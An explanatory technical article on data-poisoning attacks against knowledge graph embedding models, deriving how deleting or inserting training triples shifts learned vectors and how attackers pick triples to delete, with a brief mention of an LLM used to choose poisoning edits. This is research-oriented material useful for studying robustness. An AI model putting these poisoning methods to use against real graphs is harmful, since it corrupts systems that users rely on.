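# Adversarial deletion and adversarial addition of training facts in knowledge graph embeddings

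## Knowledge graphs, embeddings and the two kinds of edit

A knowledge graph stores facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Search engines, recommender systems and question-answering systems draw on such graphs, and many of them also need facts that the graph lacks. The usual tool for predicting these missing facts is a knowledge graph embedding (KGE), a model that gives each entity and relation a vector and uses the vectors to calculate how plausible any fact is. The model learns the vectors from the recorded facts, so anyone who can change those facts before training can change its predictions. An attacker can remove a true fact, which is called an adversarial deletion, or insert a false one, which is called an adversarial addition. Both are forms of data poisoning, an attack on a model through its training data.

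### Triples, and the triples that are missing

A triple is a fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object. In *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, Nickel, Murphy and colleagues (2015) break one sentence about the actor Leonard Nimoy into five triples, including (LeonardNimoy, played, Spock) and (Spock, characterIn, StarTrek). The triples form a graph in which entities are nodes and each triple is a labelled arrow from subject to object. By the review's count, Freebase, a general knowledge base that volunteers edited, held 637 million facts about 40 million entities.

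Freebase was still missing many facts. It had no place of birth for 71% of the people in it, although its own schema made that property mandatory. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) adds that 75% had no nationality, and cites a study in which 69% to 99% of the entries in popular knowledge bases lacked some property that others of their class had. These percentages are about ten years old and should not be applied to today's graphs, but the causes are likely to last longer. Experts who enter facts by hand are accurate but slow, volunteers leave gaps, and programs that extract facts from text miss many. False facts were unusual by comparison. Nickel and colleagues give accuracy estimates of over 95% for YAGO2, a graph built largely from Wikipedia, and 99% for Freebase.

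Under the closed-world assumption, a triple missing from the graph is false, so if no triple links Nimoy to Star Wars, he was not in it. Under the open-world assumption, the missing triple is unknown, which is the safer reading when cast lists often stop at the main actors. According to *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), the closed-world assumption works very well for birthplace, nationality and gender, which everybody has and which take one value or a few. It is hard to apply to spouses, because nothing in an entry shows whether the list of them is complete.

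Link prediction fills gaps in a knowledge graph by ranking the entities that could be the missing object for a given subject and relation, or the missing subject for a given relation and object. It works because facts overlap. For example, knowing a person's city of birth nearly determines their country of birth. But Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, point out that John may not be Greek even if he was born in Athens and Athens is in Greece. The prediction also has to weigh other facts about John, and embeddings are one way to do that.

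### Four ways to score a triple

Here s, r and o are the vectors of the subject, relation and object. A scoring function f maps them to one number, which is higher for more plausible triples. Four models are common in the attack literature, and they differ mainly in this function.

TransE treats a relation as a step through space. Start at the subject, add the relation, and you should land near the object:

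f(s, r, o) = −‖s + r − o‖

If Athens is at (1, 2), Greece is at (4, 2), and the relation located_in is the vector (3, 0), the triple (Athens, located_in, Greece) scores 0, the highest possible value. Replacing Greece with an entity at (4, 6) would lower the score to −4.

DistMult, which *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014) introduced, multiplies the three vectors component by component and adds up the products:

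f(s, r, o) = Σᵢ sᵢ rᵢ oᵢ

Because the order of the factors doesn't change a product, DistMult gives "Athens is located in Greece" and "Greece is located in Athens" the same score. *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) describes this symmetry as "clearly unrealistic". DistMult is still a strong baseline with the right settings.

ComplEx repairs the symmetry with complex numbers. It uses the same sum, except that the object's vector enters as its complex conjugate ō (the sign of the imaginary part flips), and the score is the real part of the result:

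f(s, r, o) = Re(Σᵢ sᵢ rᵢ ōᵢ)

In a one-component example with r = i, s = 1 and o = i, the score is i · 1 · (−i) = 1. Swapping subject and object gives i · i · 1 = −1. A relation with a purely imaginary vector changes the sign of its score when the entities trade places, while one with a purely real vector keeps the same score, so the model can fit both "is part of" and "is similar to".

ConvE, from Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, puts a small neural network in front of the final product. It reshapes the subject and relation vectors into two rectangular grids S and R, stacks them, and slides a set of filters ω over the stack, as an image classifier would over a picture. It then flattens the output into one long vector, uses a matrix W to bring that vector down to the length of an entity vector, and takes the dot product with the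 object:

f(s, r, o) = g(vec(g([S; R] ∗ ω)) W) · o

Here g sets negative values to zero, vec does the flattening and ∗ stands for the sliding of the filters.

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, sort these models into two families. Additive models shift the subject's vector by the relation's and measure its distance from the object's. TransE is the simplest, while others first project the entities into a relation-specific space. Multiplicative models, which include DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, multiply the relation by some combination of the two entities, in ConvE's case a rather elaborate one. An edit to the training data moves the vectors differently in the two families, and some attack methods work on only one family.

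### Training against invented falsehoods

A graph contains only facts that somebody took to be true. A model that saw nothing else could score every triple high and make no training error, so it needs counterexamples, and the standard way of getting them is to invent them. Trouillon and colleagues take a recorded triple, replace its subject or its object with a random entity, and label the result false. For each triple, with label y = 1 if recorded and y = −1 if invented, training then lowers the loss

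log(1 + exp(−y · f(s, r, o)))

which is small when recorded triples score high and invented ones low. More counterexamples helped, up to a point: on one benchmark accuracy rose until there were 100 per recorded triple and fell at 200. Dettmers and colleagues go further, score each subject and relation against every entity at once, and count all unrecorded objects as false.

This fits poorly with the open-world assumption, under which triples missing from the graph are unknown, because training treats some or all of them as false. This usually does little harm, since a random swap nearly always produces a false triple. Freebase listed over 250,000 films, for example, and any one actor appears in very few. But a true triple missing from the graph can also be used as a false example, so an attacker who deletes a true triple makes it possible for training to treat it as false.

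### Filtered ranking, MRR and Hits@k

Researchers test how well a trained model completes true triples held back from training. For each test triple (s, r, o), they put every entity in the object's place, score the resulting triples, and check where the correct one ranks. They then do the same for the subject.

A question may have several right answers. If the query is "Which films did James Cameron direct?" and the test triple names *Titanic*, a model that ranks *Avatar* first has made no mistake. Filtered ranking therefore removes every other candidate that would complete a fact already in the training, validation or test data. The filtered rank is 1 plus the number of remaining candidates that score higher than the test answer. On FB15k, an older benchmark, filtering raises ComplEx's mean reciprocal rank from 0.242 to 0.692. A correct answer that is missing from the data still counts as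 an error, because the filter can only remove recorded facts.

Two measures sum up the ranks. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank, and Hits@k is the share of right answers at rank k or better. Suppose three test answers come out at ranks 1, 4 and 20:

MRR = (1/1 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 3 = 1.30 / 3 ≈ 0.43

Hits@1 is 1/3, since one of the three answers ranks first, and Hits@10 is 2/3. If an attack pushes the first answer from rank 1 to rank 2, MRR drops to 0.27 and Hits@1 to zero, while Hits@10 stays at 2/3. If the attack instead pushes the third answer from rank 20 to rank 200, MRR drops only to about 0.42. MRR mostly measures changes at the very top of the list, where attack experiments usually pick their targets.

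### The two edits on a small graph

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the attacks with fraud detection. Their graph links people and bank accounts, and the model has to judge a triple that is not in it: (Sam, allied_with, Joe). This is the target triple. The original model rates it true, and the attacker wants a retrained model to rate it false. To make the example concrete, let the training graph consist of five triples:

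- (Sam, holds, Account_7)
- (Joe, holds, Account_7)
- (Max, holds, Account_7)
- (Sam, allied_with, Max)
- (Ann, holds, Account_9)

Sam and Max share an account and are allies. Sam and Joe share the same account, so it is reasonable to guess that they are allies too.

An adversarial deletion removes (Joe, holds, Account_7), which leaves Joe with no recorded link to Sam's circle and the guess without support. An adversarial addition keeps all five triples and inserts a false sixth, such as (Joe, holds, Account_9). The evidence for the alliance remains, but training must now also fit Joe's vector to an account that has nothing to do with Sam. This may not move the vector far enough to change the guess.

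The target's neighbourhood is the set of triples that contain Sam or Joe, as subject or object. Here there are three: the two in which they hold Account_7 and the one that allies Sam with Max. An attacker who can only delete triples from the neighbourhood therefore has three options. False triples that could be added are far more numerous, even in a toy graph. In FB15k-237, the larger of the two benchmarks in common use, there are 272,115 training triples to delete and about 50 billion possible combinations of subject, relation and object to add.

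### What the attacker knows, and how a test runs

Experiments differ in how much access they give the attacker. Bhardwaj and colleagues follow two earlier attack papers from 2019 and give a lot. In their "white-box" setting, the attacker knows the model's architecture and can read its learned vectors, but cannot change either directly and can only edit the training triples. The attacker may make one edit per target, in the target's neighbourhood, and each experiment allows either deletions or additions but not both.

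A black-box attacker does not use the embedding model's internals. *LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to choose the edit from the graph's structure and the text descriptions of its entities. It keeps the limit of one triple per target and uses the same four embedding models and two benchmarks as Bhardwaj and colleagues did four years earlier.

Both attacks are targeted, meaning the attacker knows which prediction he wants to spoil. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, consider this unrealistic. They argue that someone who tampers with the graph behind an online shop cannot know which pairs of user and item the system will later judge. Their attacker sees neither the test triples nor the model, has a fixed number of edits for the whole graph, and tries to lower accuracy everywhere. The objection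 seems right for the shop but weaker for the fraud case, where Sam knows which link he wants to hide. The two settings are probably best treated as models of different attackers.

To test an attack, researchers train a model on the original graph, choose and apply the edits, then train a new model on the edited graph with the same settings and compare how the two models rank the target triples. Bhardwaj and colleagues target test triples that the original model ranked first, using 100 of them where that many exist. MRR on the targets therefore starts at 1.00. A hundred edits amount to less than 0.04% of the training triples in FB15k-237.

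Because the targets all start at rank 1, their ranks can't improve. Some ranked first only through luck in the original training run, so retraining will lower the MRR even if the edits have no effect. Attacks are therefore compared with a baseline that makes the same number of edits at random, and only the drop beyond the baseline's is attributed to the attack. On FB15k-237, MRR is already between 0.63 and 0.75 after random edits anywhere in the graph.

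### The benchmarks

Nearly all the evidence comes from two graphs. FB15k-237 is an extract from Freebase with many facts about films, actors, awards and sport. WN18RR comes from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between their meanings, such as "is a kind of" and "is a part of". Each is a cleaned version of an older benchmark.

| Benchmark | Entities | Relations | Training triples | Training triples per entity |
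|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 14,951 | 1,345 | 483,142 | 32.3 |
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 237 | 272,115 | 18.7 |
| WN18 | 40,943 | 18 | 141,442 | 3.5 |
| WN18RR | 40,943 | 11 | 86,835 | 2.1 |

(Bhardwaj and colleagues give slightly lower entity counts for the two newer graphs, 14,505 and 40,559, because they drop test and validation triples whose entities never occur in training.)

The last column shows the difference that matters most for attacks: FB15k-237 has about nine times as many training triples per entity as WN18RR. A prediction in WN18RR therefore rests on fewer facts, and one edit can change it more. Individual entities can be far from these averages, since Freebase has hubs. Dettmers and colleagues mention that over 10,000 "was born in" arrows point at the United States.

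The older versions, WN18 and FB15k, fell out of favour because many of their test triples were training triples in reverse, such as (feline, hyponym, cat) in the test set and (cat, hypernym, feline) in the training set. Dettmers and colleagues measured this leakage with a simple rule that only looked for such reversals. It reached an MRR of 0.963 on WN18, better than any of the embedding models they compared it with, and 0.660 on FB15k. An attack on such a graph would largely consist of finding and deleting the one reversed triple.

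The cleaning worked fully on FB15k-237, where the same rule scores 0.010. The rule still scores 0.35 on WN18RR because symmetric relations such as "similar to" remain in the dataset, and the training set may contain a symmetric test fact with its two entities swapped. Roughly a third of WN18RR's test answers therefore depend on a single triple that is easy to identify. Targets that a model ranks first are likely to include many of these, so a large effect of deletion on WN18RR may not be typical of sparse graphs in general.

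TransE performs so badly on WN18RR that Bhardwaj and colleagues found only 15 test triples it ranked first, compared with more than 1,100 for each of the other three models. Any percentage for TransE on WN18RR is therefore based on 15 targets and calls for caution.

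## What a removed or inserted triple does to the learned vectors

During training, every triple that contains an entity pulls on that entity's vector, and the vector settles where the pulls cancel out. Inserting or removing a triple changes this balance, so the vector settles somewhere else. How far it moves depends on the strength of the added or removed pull and on how firmly the other triples hold the vector in place.

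*Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) introduces CRIAGE, which uses a formula to estimate how much one edit will change the target's score. This avoids retraining the model for every candidate edit. The formula predicts that a well-chosen addition will have a much larger effect than a deletion, but experiments that retrain the model mostly find that deletions have the larger effect.

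### The shift after an addition

Let the target be (s, r, o), and let the attacker add a false triple (s′, r′, o) with the same object. The derivation covers models whose score is a dot product

f(s, r, o) = z · o

where z combines the vectors of the subject and the relation. In DistMult, z is their component-by-component product, and in ConvE it is the output of the neural network. The false triple has its own combined vector z′.

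The model turns a score into a probability with the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so its probability for the false triple before the edit is φ = σ(z′ · o). Adding the triple to the training data adds −log φ to the loss. The gradient of this new term with respect to o is

−(1 − φ) z′

Training moves against the gradient, so the new term pulls o in the direction of z′ with a strength of 1 − φ. The pull is stronger when the model's probability for the triple was lower before the update.

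Before the edit, the gradient of the loss at o is zero, because training has converged. After retraining, the gradient of the enlarged loss must be zero at some new position ō. CRIAGE finds this position by treating the gradient as a straight line near o, which is a first-order Taylor expansion. The slope of that line is the curvature of the loss. It consists of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the original loss with respect to o, and a contribution from the new triple:

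0 ≈ −(1 − φ) z′ᵀ + (H + φ(1 − φ) z′ᵀz′)(ō − o)

Here z′ is a row vector, so z′ᵀz′ is a square matrix with as many rows as the embedding has dimensions. Solving for the shift gives

ō − o ≈ (1 − φ)(H + φ(1 − φ) z′ᵀz′)⁻¹ z′ᵀ

If we assume that s and r stay fixed, the target's score then changes by z · (ō − o). To lower the score, the attacker needs a triple that the model rates as implausible and whose z′ points away from z.

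The same steps work for an edit that shares the target's subject, with the roles of subject and object swapped. An edit that links the target's subject and object through a different relation moves both entities' vectors, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues add the two effects.

### The shift after a removal, and a sign error

Removing a training triple (s′, r′, o) takes −log φ out of the loss. The vector loses a pull towards z′ and drifts the other way. Pezeshkpour and colleagues give the estimate for removal as the addition formula with a minus sign in front:

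ō − o ≈ −(1 − φ)(H + φ(1 − φ) z′ᵀz′)⁻¹ z′ᵀ

Repeating the derivation for a removal gives a different result. H is the curvature of the original loss, so it already includes the share φ(1 − φ) z′ᵀz′ that comes from the triple in question. Removing the triple removes this share:

ō − o ≈ −(1 − φ)(H − φ(1 − φ) z′ᵀz′)⁻¹ z′ᵀ

The printed formula adds the deleted triple's share of the curvature a second time when it should subtract it. The formula would still be wrong if H were the curvature of the remaining triples alone, because the extra term should then be absent. The error understates the effect of a deletion, but only slightly when φ is close to 1 or H is large.

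### A worked example

Suppose that the loss curves equally in all directions, so that H = h · I, where I is the identity matrix, and that z′ has length 1. The matrix inverse then becomes an ordinary division, and the score change for an addition is

(1 − φ)(z · z′) / (h + φ(1 − φ))

With h = 0.5, adding a false triple with φ = 0.05 and an alignment z · z′ of −0.8 changes the target's score by 0.95 × (−0.8) / 0.5475 ≈ −1.39. By the printed formula, removing a true triple that supports the target, with φ = 0.9 and an alignment of 0.8, changes the score by −0.1 × 0.8 / 0.59 ≈ −0.14.

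| Edit | φ | z · z′ | Score change at h = 0.5 | Score change at h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.05 | −0.8 | −1.39 | −0.15 |
| Deletion, printed formula | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Deletion, corrected sign | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.20 | −0.02 |

If the target started with a probability of 0.90, the addition at h = 0.5 would lower it to about 0.69, and the deletion, with the sign corrected, would lower it to about 0.88. Correcting the sign narrows the gap from a factor of ten to a factor of seven. Most of the remaining gap comes from the factor 1 − φ, which is 0.95 for the false triple and 0.1 for the true one. Because this factor is small for a triple that the model has already learned well, removing such a triple changes little by this estimate.

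### Why well-connected entities move less

The two columns of the table differ only in h, and a tenfold increase in h shrinks both edits by a factor of roughly ten. The number of facts about an entity is a large part of what determines h. For a dot-product model, H is a sum over the triples that the model scores for that entity:

H = Σⱼ φⱼ(1 − φⱼ) zⱼᵀzⱼ

plus whatever the training procedure adds to keep the vectors small. Each term is zero or positive in every direction, so more facts mean more curvature and a smaller shift. One edit to an entity with two facts changes a large part of what holds its vector in place, whereas an entity with 200 facts hardly moves.

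Zhang, Zheng and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) from the training objective of a different set of models. They used it to explain why their attacks worked better on WN18 than on the denser FB15k. Bhardwaj and colleagues add that a prediction in FB15k-237 probably depends on a group of triples, so if one is removed, the others still support the prediction.

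Relation vectors are harder to move than entity vectors, because relations occur in far more triples. FB15k has about 359 training triples per relation, and WN18RR has about 7,900. Both 2019 papers therefore treat the relation vectors as fixed when they estimate the effect of a few edits.

The formula can fail for some entities at the other extreme because it requires inverting a matrix. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that H is positive definite in practice, which guarantees that the inverse exists. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the published code on their ConvE models, it stopped because the matrix had no inverse. This can happen if an entity has fewer triples than its vector has dimensions, or if the model fits all of them so well that φ(1 − φ) is almost zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that different training settings might avoid the problem, but they know of no systematic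 way to find them.

### How well the estimate matches retraining

Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked the estimate on two very small graphs. Nations has 14 entities and 1,592 training triples, and Kinship has 104 entities and 4,006. They used 10-dimensional vectors and picked 10 random targets. For deletions, they removed each of a target's neighbouring triples in turn, retrained the model each time and recorded the exact change in score. For additions, they added each of 200 random triples that shared the target's object in turn, and retrained and recorded the change in the same way. They then compared the ranking of the candidates by true effect with the ranking from each estimate.

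| Spearman rank correlation with retraining | Nations, adding | Nations, removing | Kinship, adding | Kinship, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Influence function, all vectors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Influence function without curvature | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Model's own score for the triple | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 |

An influence function is a more general estimate of the same kind that allows every vector in the model to change. It was slightly more accurate than CRIAGE but ran out of memory above 10 dimensions. Leaving out the curvature matrix H ruined the estimate on the Nations dataset. The model's score for a triple did not help predict the triple's effect.

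These are good results for ranking candidates of one kind, but they don't show which kind of edit is stronger, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the effects. If CRIAGE overstated every addition tenfold and got every deletion right, all four of its correlations would be the same. The additions were also random, whereas an attacker would look for an extreme one, where a straight-line approximation is least reliable. Both graphs are dense, with about 114 triples per entity in Nations and 39 in Kinship, compared with 2 in WN18RR. This density probably also made the sign error harder to notice, since the disputed term is small next to a large H.

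### Why retraining favours deletion

On WN18RR, the best single deletion that Bhardwaj and colleagues found lowered DistMult's MRR on the targets by 75%, and the best single addition lowered it by 11%. Several assumptions behind the estimate could explain a reversal this large. The explanations below are inferences from the formula and the training procedure, since no experiment here tests them separately.

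CRIAGE assumes that only the vector of the shared entity, o, changes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues justify this by saying that the effect on the target's subject and relation is secondary and takes a lot of computation to calculate. But the false triple also has a subject, s′, and training can fit the triple by changing the vector of s′ instead of o. As this raises the triple's probability, the triple has less effect on o.

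In the worked example, let the object keep its curvature of h = 0.5, and let s′ be an obscure entity with a curvature of 0.05, which makes it ten times easier to move. Suppose that each vector moves by (1 − φ) divided by its own curvature, where φ is now the false triple's probability after retraining, and that the two moves raise the false triple's score by their sum. The target's score then falls by about 1.27 if s′ stays fixed, but by only about 0.32 if s′ can move. In the second case, the model learns the false triple, giving it a probability of 0.80. An attacker would therefore do better to choose a well-connected s′, which is harder to move.

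Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a case that fits this account. For TransE on WN18RR, the most influential training triple for a target (s, has_part, o) was typically another triple of the form (s₁, has_part, s). Removing it broke the hierarchy and hurt the prediction. Adding a false (s₂, has_part, s) left the hierarchy usable, and these chosen additions hurt the prediction no more than random ones in the target's neighbourhood. In TransE, training can fit the false triple by placing s₂ one has_part vector before s, without moving s or o. The case is more an illustration than a test because only 15 targets were available for this model.

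The estimate also depends on which z′ the attacker can obtain. The example assumed an alignment of −0.8. The formula puts no limit on the effect of an addition. If z′ points away from both z and o, φ stays near zero and the effect keeps growing as z′ gets longer. A real triple can only use a z′ that comes from an existing entity and an existing relation. YAGO3-10, a graph with 123,170 entities, has up to 4.5 million such pairs for one target, but there may be none whose z′ is close to the ideal vector. CRIAGE first searches for the ideal vector and then converts it into a real pair, and some of the estimated effect may be lost in the conversion.

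A deletion doesn't have this difficulty. Training has already fitted the deleted triple to the same object as the target, so z and z′ are likely to point in similar directions. The attacker only has to find the neighbour with the most influence, and deleting it adds no new pull for another entity to absorb.

### A deleted fact can become a false example

CRIAGE's derivation adds the edited triple's term to the loss or removes it. But when training treats an unrecorded triple as false, that triple also has a term in the loss. Deleting a true triple can therefore change its label from true to false, and inserting a false one can do the reverse.

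Pezeshkpour and colleagues use the procedure of Dettmers and colleagues, which scores each recorded pair of subject and relation against every entity. If a triple carries the label "false", its loss is −log(1 − φ), which pushes o away from z′ with a strength of φ. Deleting a true triple removes a pull of 1 − φ and adds a push of φ, for a total change of

(1 − φ) + φ = 1

For the triple with φ = 0.9, the force behind the deletion rises from 0.1 to 1. Inserting a false triple also changes the force by 1 in total, but this is a smaller increase, from 0.95. The curvature doesn't change, because the true and false versions of the loss have the same second derivative. The deletion and the addition in the worked example now both lower the target's score by 1.60 at h = 0.5 and by 0.16 at h = 5, so the addition no longer has an advantage. If the movement of s′ also weakens an addition, deletion should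 lower the score more.

The deleted triple's label turns false only if the remaining data still lead the model to score that triple. In the fraud example, Joe holds no other account, so deleting (Joe, holds, Account_7) leaves no training example that starts from "Joe holds". But Sam and Max still hold Account_7, so a model that also trains in the other direction, predicting who holds that account, will treat Joe as a wrong answer.

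Bhardwaj and colleagues trained in both directions, with a slightly different loss in which the probabilities of all candidate answers add up to 1. If a question has four recorded answers, each can have a probability of about 0.25. Each answer's own triple then pulls with a strength of 0.75, and the other three triples together push against it with the same strength. Deleting one triple removes its pull, so nothing balances the push from the other three. At least for questions with several answers, a deletion again has far more force than the 0.1 in the original example.

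Random counterexamples have a much weaker effect. Suppose that training generates 100 false triples for each triple in the data, half of them by swapping the object. FB15k has 14,951 entities, so a particular swap would come up about once in 300 passes through the data. A deleted triple can appear as a false example more often if many remaining triples share its relation and one of its entities, but most deleted triples will rarely appear this way.

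Zhang and colleagues attacked models that train on such samples and still found deletion stronger, with fewer edits per target, so label reversal is probably not the whole explanation. Their WN18 results are weak evidence either way because of the reversed triples in that graph's test set.

The accuracy check on Nations and Kinship also gives some reason for doubt. If every deletion there had reversed a label, the force would have been 1 for all candidates, and an estimate using 1 − φ should have ranked many of them in the wrong order. The close match suggests that reversal had little effect in that test or that φ differed little between candidates.

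### What happens to TransE's relation vectors

TransE needs a separate derivation because its score is a distance. Pezeshkpour and colleagues give one in an appendix, but they write the score as ‖s + r − o‖, omitting the minus sign that makes nearby objects plausible. With the minus sign restored, an added triple pulls o straight towards s′ + r′. It also pulls r′ towards o − s′, the vector from the false subject to the false object. A single edit hardly changes the vector of a relation with hundreds of other triples, but thousands of edits can change it noticeably.

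Zhao and colleagues selected FB15k-237 relations from four groups, concerning films, people, music genres and locations, and compared the similarity of their TransE vectors before and after deletion and addition attacks. Relations in the same group had similar vectors before the attacks, and the groups were still visible after deletions. After additions, the similarity within the groups had clearly fallen, and the groups were no longer visible in the vectors.

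This matches how TransE behaved in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. On FB15k-237 it was more vulnerable to additions than to deletions, while most of the embedding models they tested coped better with additions. They conclude that the blurred relation vectors explain the exception. The comparison covers selected relations in one model on one graph, so it shows that blurred vectors and vulnerability to additions occur together, but not whether one causes the other.

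The mechanism is plausible, though, because TransE learns a single translation vector for each relation, which all triples with that relation share. Deleting some of these triples leaves the vector roughly the same, since the remaining ones mostly pull it in the same direction. False triples pull it in other directions, and training has to fit the vector to them as well. At a budget of 10% of the training triples, the attacker adds about 27,000 false ones, or 115 per relation on average. Random additions lowered TransE's overall MRR almost as much as those that Zhao and colleagues designed, which suggests that any inconsistent facts are enough to lower it.

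This is consistent with the earlier result for single edits. A model can fit one false triple mostly by changing the vector of an obscure entity in it, but tens of thousands of false triples involve entities and relations that many other predictions use.

### How the effect fades with distance

An edit can also affect a target indirectly. Suppose the attacker changes a fact about an entity that is linked to the target's subject but isn't part of the target. That entity's vector moves, training then adjusts its neighbours' vectors, and some of that change carries over to the target's vectors. Zhang and colleagues call the edited entity a proxy.

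Their method starts at the target entity and finds the direction in which moving it would lower the score fastest. It then finds the fixed-length shift in the next entity on the path that would best make the target entity's new position fit the fact linking the two. It repeats this step for each entity up to the proxy, then looks for triples to add or delete at the proxy that would produce the required shift.

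Each entity along the way weakens the effect, for the same reason that direct edits move well-connected entities less. In a simplified TransE with squared distances, the vector of an entity with n facts settles at the average of n positions, one for each fact. When one neighbour moves by a distance δ, the entity therefore moves by δ/n. The average entity occurs as subject or object in about 65 training triples in FB15k and 7 in WN18, so one step passes on about 1.5% of the movement in FB15k and 14% in WN18. Two steps pass on about 0.02% and 2%.

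Zhang and colleagues build this into their choice of path with a penalty:

λ log(average number of facts + largest number of facts)

Both numbers refer to the entities that the effect has to pass through, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The expression includes the largest number because one hub can block a path even if all the other entities on it are easy to move. They propose this expression as a rule of thumb and don't derive it. As printed, the sum has no terms for one-step paths, the only length they tested, so its range is probably a misprint.

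In their experiments, indirect attacks needed far more edits and still did less damage:

| Attack on TransE, WN18 | Edits per target | MRR on targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.39 |
| Direct deletion | 1 | 0.11 |
| Indirect deletion | 5 | 0.35 |
| Direct addition | 6 | 0.21 |
| Indirect addition | 20 | 0.32 |

Random indirect edits left MRR at 0.44 after deletions and 0.42 after additions, slightly above the original value, so differences of a few hundredths may be chance variation from retraining. Deletion loses most of its advantage over addition when the edits are indirect. One direct deletion does more than six direct additions, while five indirect deletions do about as much as 20 indirect additions, or slightly less. By the averaging argument, attacks from two or more steps away should be even weaker, especially in dense graphs.

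## How the triples to delete are chosen

An attacker can delete only existing triples, and few of these share an entity with the target. At FB15k-237's average density, an entity occurs in about 37 training triples, so a target with two average entities has about 75 candidates. A comparable target in WN18RR has eight or nine. An attack can therefore score every candidate. But measuring the exact effect of a deletion requires retraining the model, and 100 targets with 75 candidates each would take 7,500 training runs.

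Attack methods avoid this by giving each candidate triple an influence score, which estimates how far the target's score would fall if the attacker removed that triple. CRIAGE's formula gives one such estimate. Other methods compare scores or vectors the model has already learned, and one does not use the model.

### Testing each triple against a shifted vector

Zhang and colleagues start, as in their indirect attacks, from the shift that would lower the target's score fastest. For the subject of a target (s, r, o), this is

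δ = −ε ∂f(s, r, o)/∂s

where ε sets the size of the step. The candidates are the training triples (s, rᵢ, oᵢ) with the same subject. Each gets a benefit score:

benefit = f(s, rᵢ, oᵢ) − λ f(s + δ, rᵢ, oᵢ)

The first term is high for a triple that the model scores as plausible, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the triple strongly influenced the current position of s. The second term, weighted by a λ that the attacker chooses, lowers the benefit of deleting a triple that would still be plausible after the shift. Such a triple helps pull s in the direction the attacker wants, so it should stay in the graph. The attacker deletes the triples with the highest benefit, up to the budget.

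Take a TransE model with s = (0, 0), r = (2, 0) and o = (3, 0). The target scores −1, and it would fit perfectly if s were at (1, 0). With ε = 1, the desired shift is (−1, 0), which would lower the target's score to −2. Suppose there are three candidates:

| Candidate | Subject position that would fit it perfectly | Score before the shift | Score after the shift | Benefit at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
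| A | (0.5, 0) | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C | (0, 2) | −2.0 | −2.24 | 0.24 |

Suppose two training triples, A and B, are equally plausible. The attacker deletes A because training on it keeps the subject's embedding near where the target triple scores well, while training on B pulls the embedding away.

In DistMult the score is linear in s, so the benefit can be written out in full. With ∘ for component-by-component multiplication, it is

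(1 − λ) f(s, rᵢ, oᵢ) + λε (r ∘ o) · (rᵢ ∘ oᵢ)

The first part does not depend on the target, and the second measures how well the candidate lines up with it. If the step is small and λ is not close to 1, the first part dominates, and the method mostly picks the triple with the highest score. In the test on Nations and Kinship, a triple's own score did not predict the effect of deleting it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found direct deletion effective against TransE but not against multiplicative models, and suggest that a score based on a difference suits additive models better. Judging from the formulas, a related reason may be that only the TransE benefit is bounded. At λ = 1, it can't exceed ε, because moving s by ε can't change any other distance by more than ε. A DistMult benefit grows with the length of the candidate's vectors, so a triple can rank first just because its vectors are long.

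### Comparing each triple with the target

Bhardwaj and colleagues borrow three families of methods that researchers use to explain a neural network's prediction by tracing it back to the training examples that influenced it.

Instance similarity compares the target with each candidate directly. A score is a single number, which is too little to compare, so the method stops one step before the score. In DistMult, this means leaving out the final sum, which gives a feature vector, s ∘ r ∘ o. For TransE, the feature vector is −(s + r − o), before the model takes its length. The method then compares the target's feature vector a with the candidate's feature vector b by their dot product, their distance or their cosine:

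cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The fraud example shows how this works. Let the model have three dimensions, with Sam = (2, 1, −1), Joe = (1, 1, 1) and allied_with = (1, 2, −1). The target (Sam, allied_with, Joe) then has the feature vector (2, 2, 1). With holds = (1, 1, 2) and Account_7 = (2, 1, 1), the triple (Joe, holds, Account_7) has the feature vector (2, 1, 2). Both vectors have length 3, so the cosine is

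(2·2 + 2·1 + 1·2) / (3 · 3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

With Max = (3, 0, 0), the target's whole neighbourhood looks like this:

| Candidate | Feature vector | Dot product | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Joe, holds, Account_7) | (2, 1, 2) | 8 | 1.41 | 0.89 |
| (Sam, holds, Account_7) | (4, 1, −2) | 8 | 3.74 | 0.58 |
| (Sam, allied_with, Max) | (6, 0, 0) | 12 | 4.58 | 0.67 |

Cosine and distance select Joe's account. The dot product selects the alliance with Max, whose feature vector is long but points in a rather different direction. Bhardwaj and colleagues think this is why the dot product produced weaker attacks than the other two measures.

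In DistMult, similarity is related to influence, though not identical to it. If the target and the candidate share the object o, the dot product of their feature vectors is Σᵢ zᵢ z′ᵢ oᵢ². This is the alignment z · z′ from CRIAGE's formula, with each component weighted by the square of the object's. It leaves out how strongly the candidate pulls on the object's embedding and how firmly other triples hold that embedding in place. The second omission probably matters little among candidates that share the same entity, but it could matter when the method chooses between a candidate that shares a well-connected object with the target and one that shares a subject with few triples, whose embedding is easier to move.

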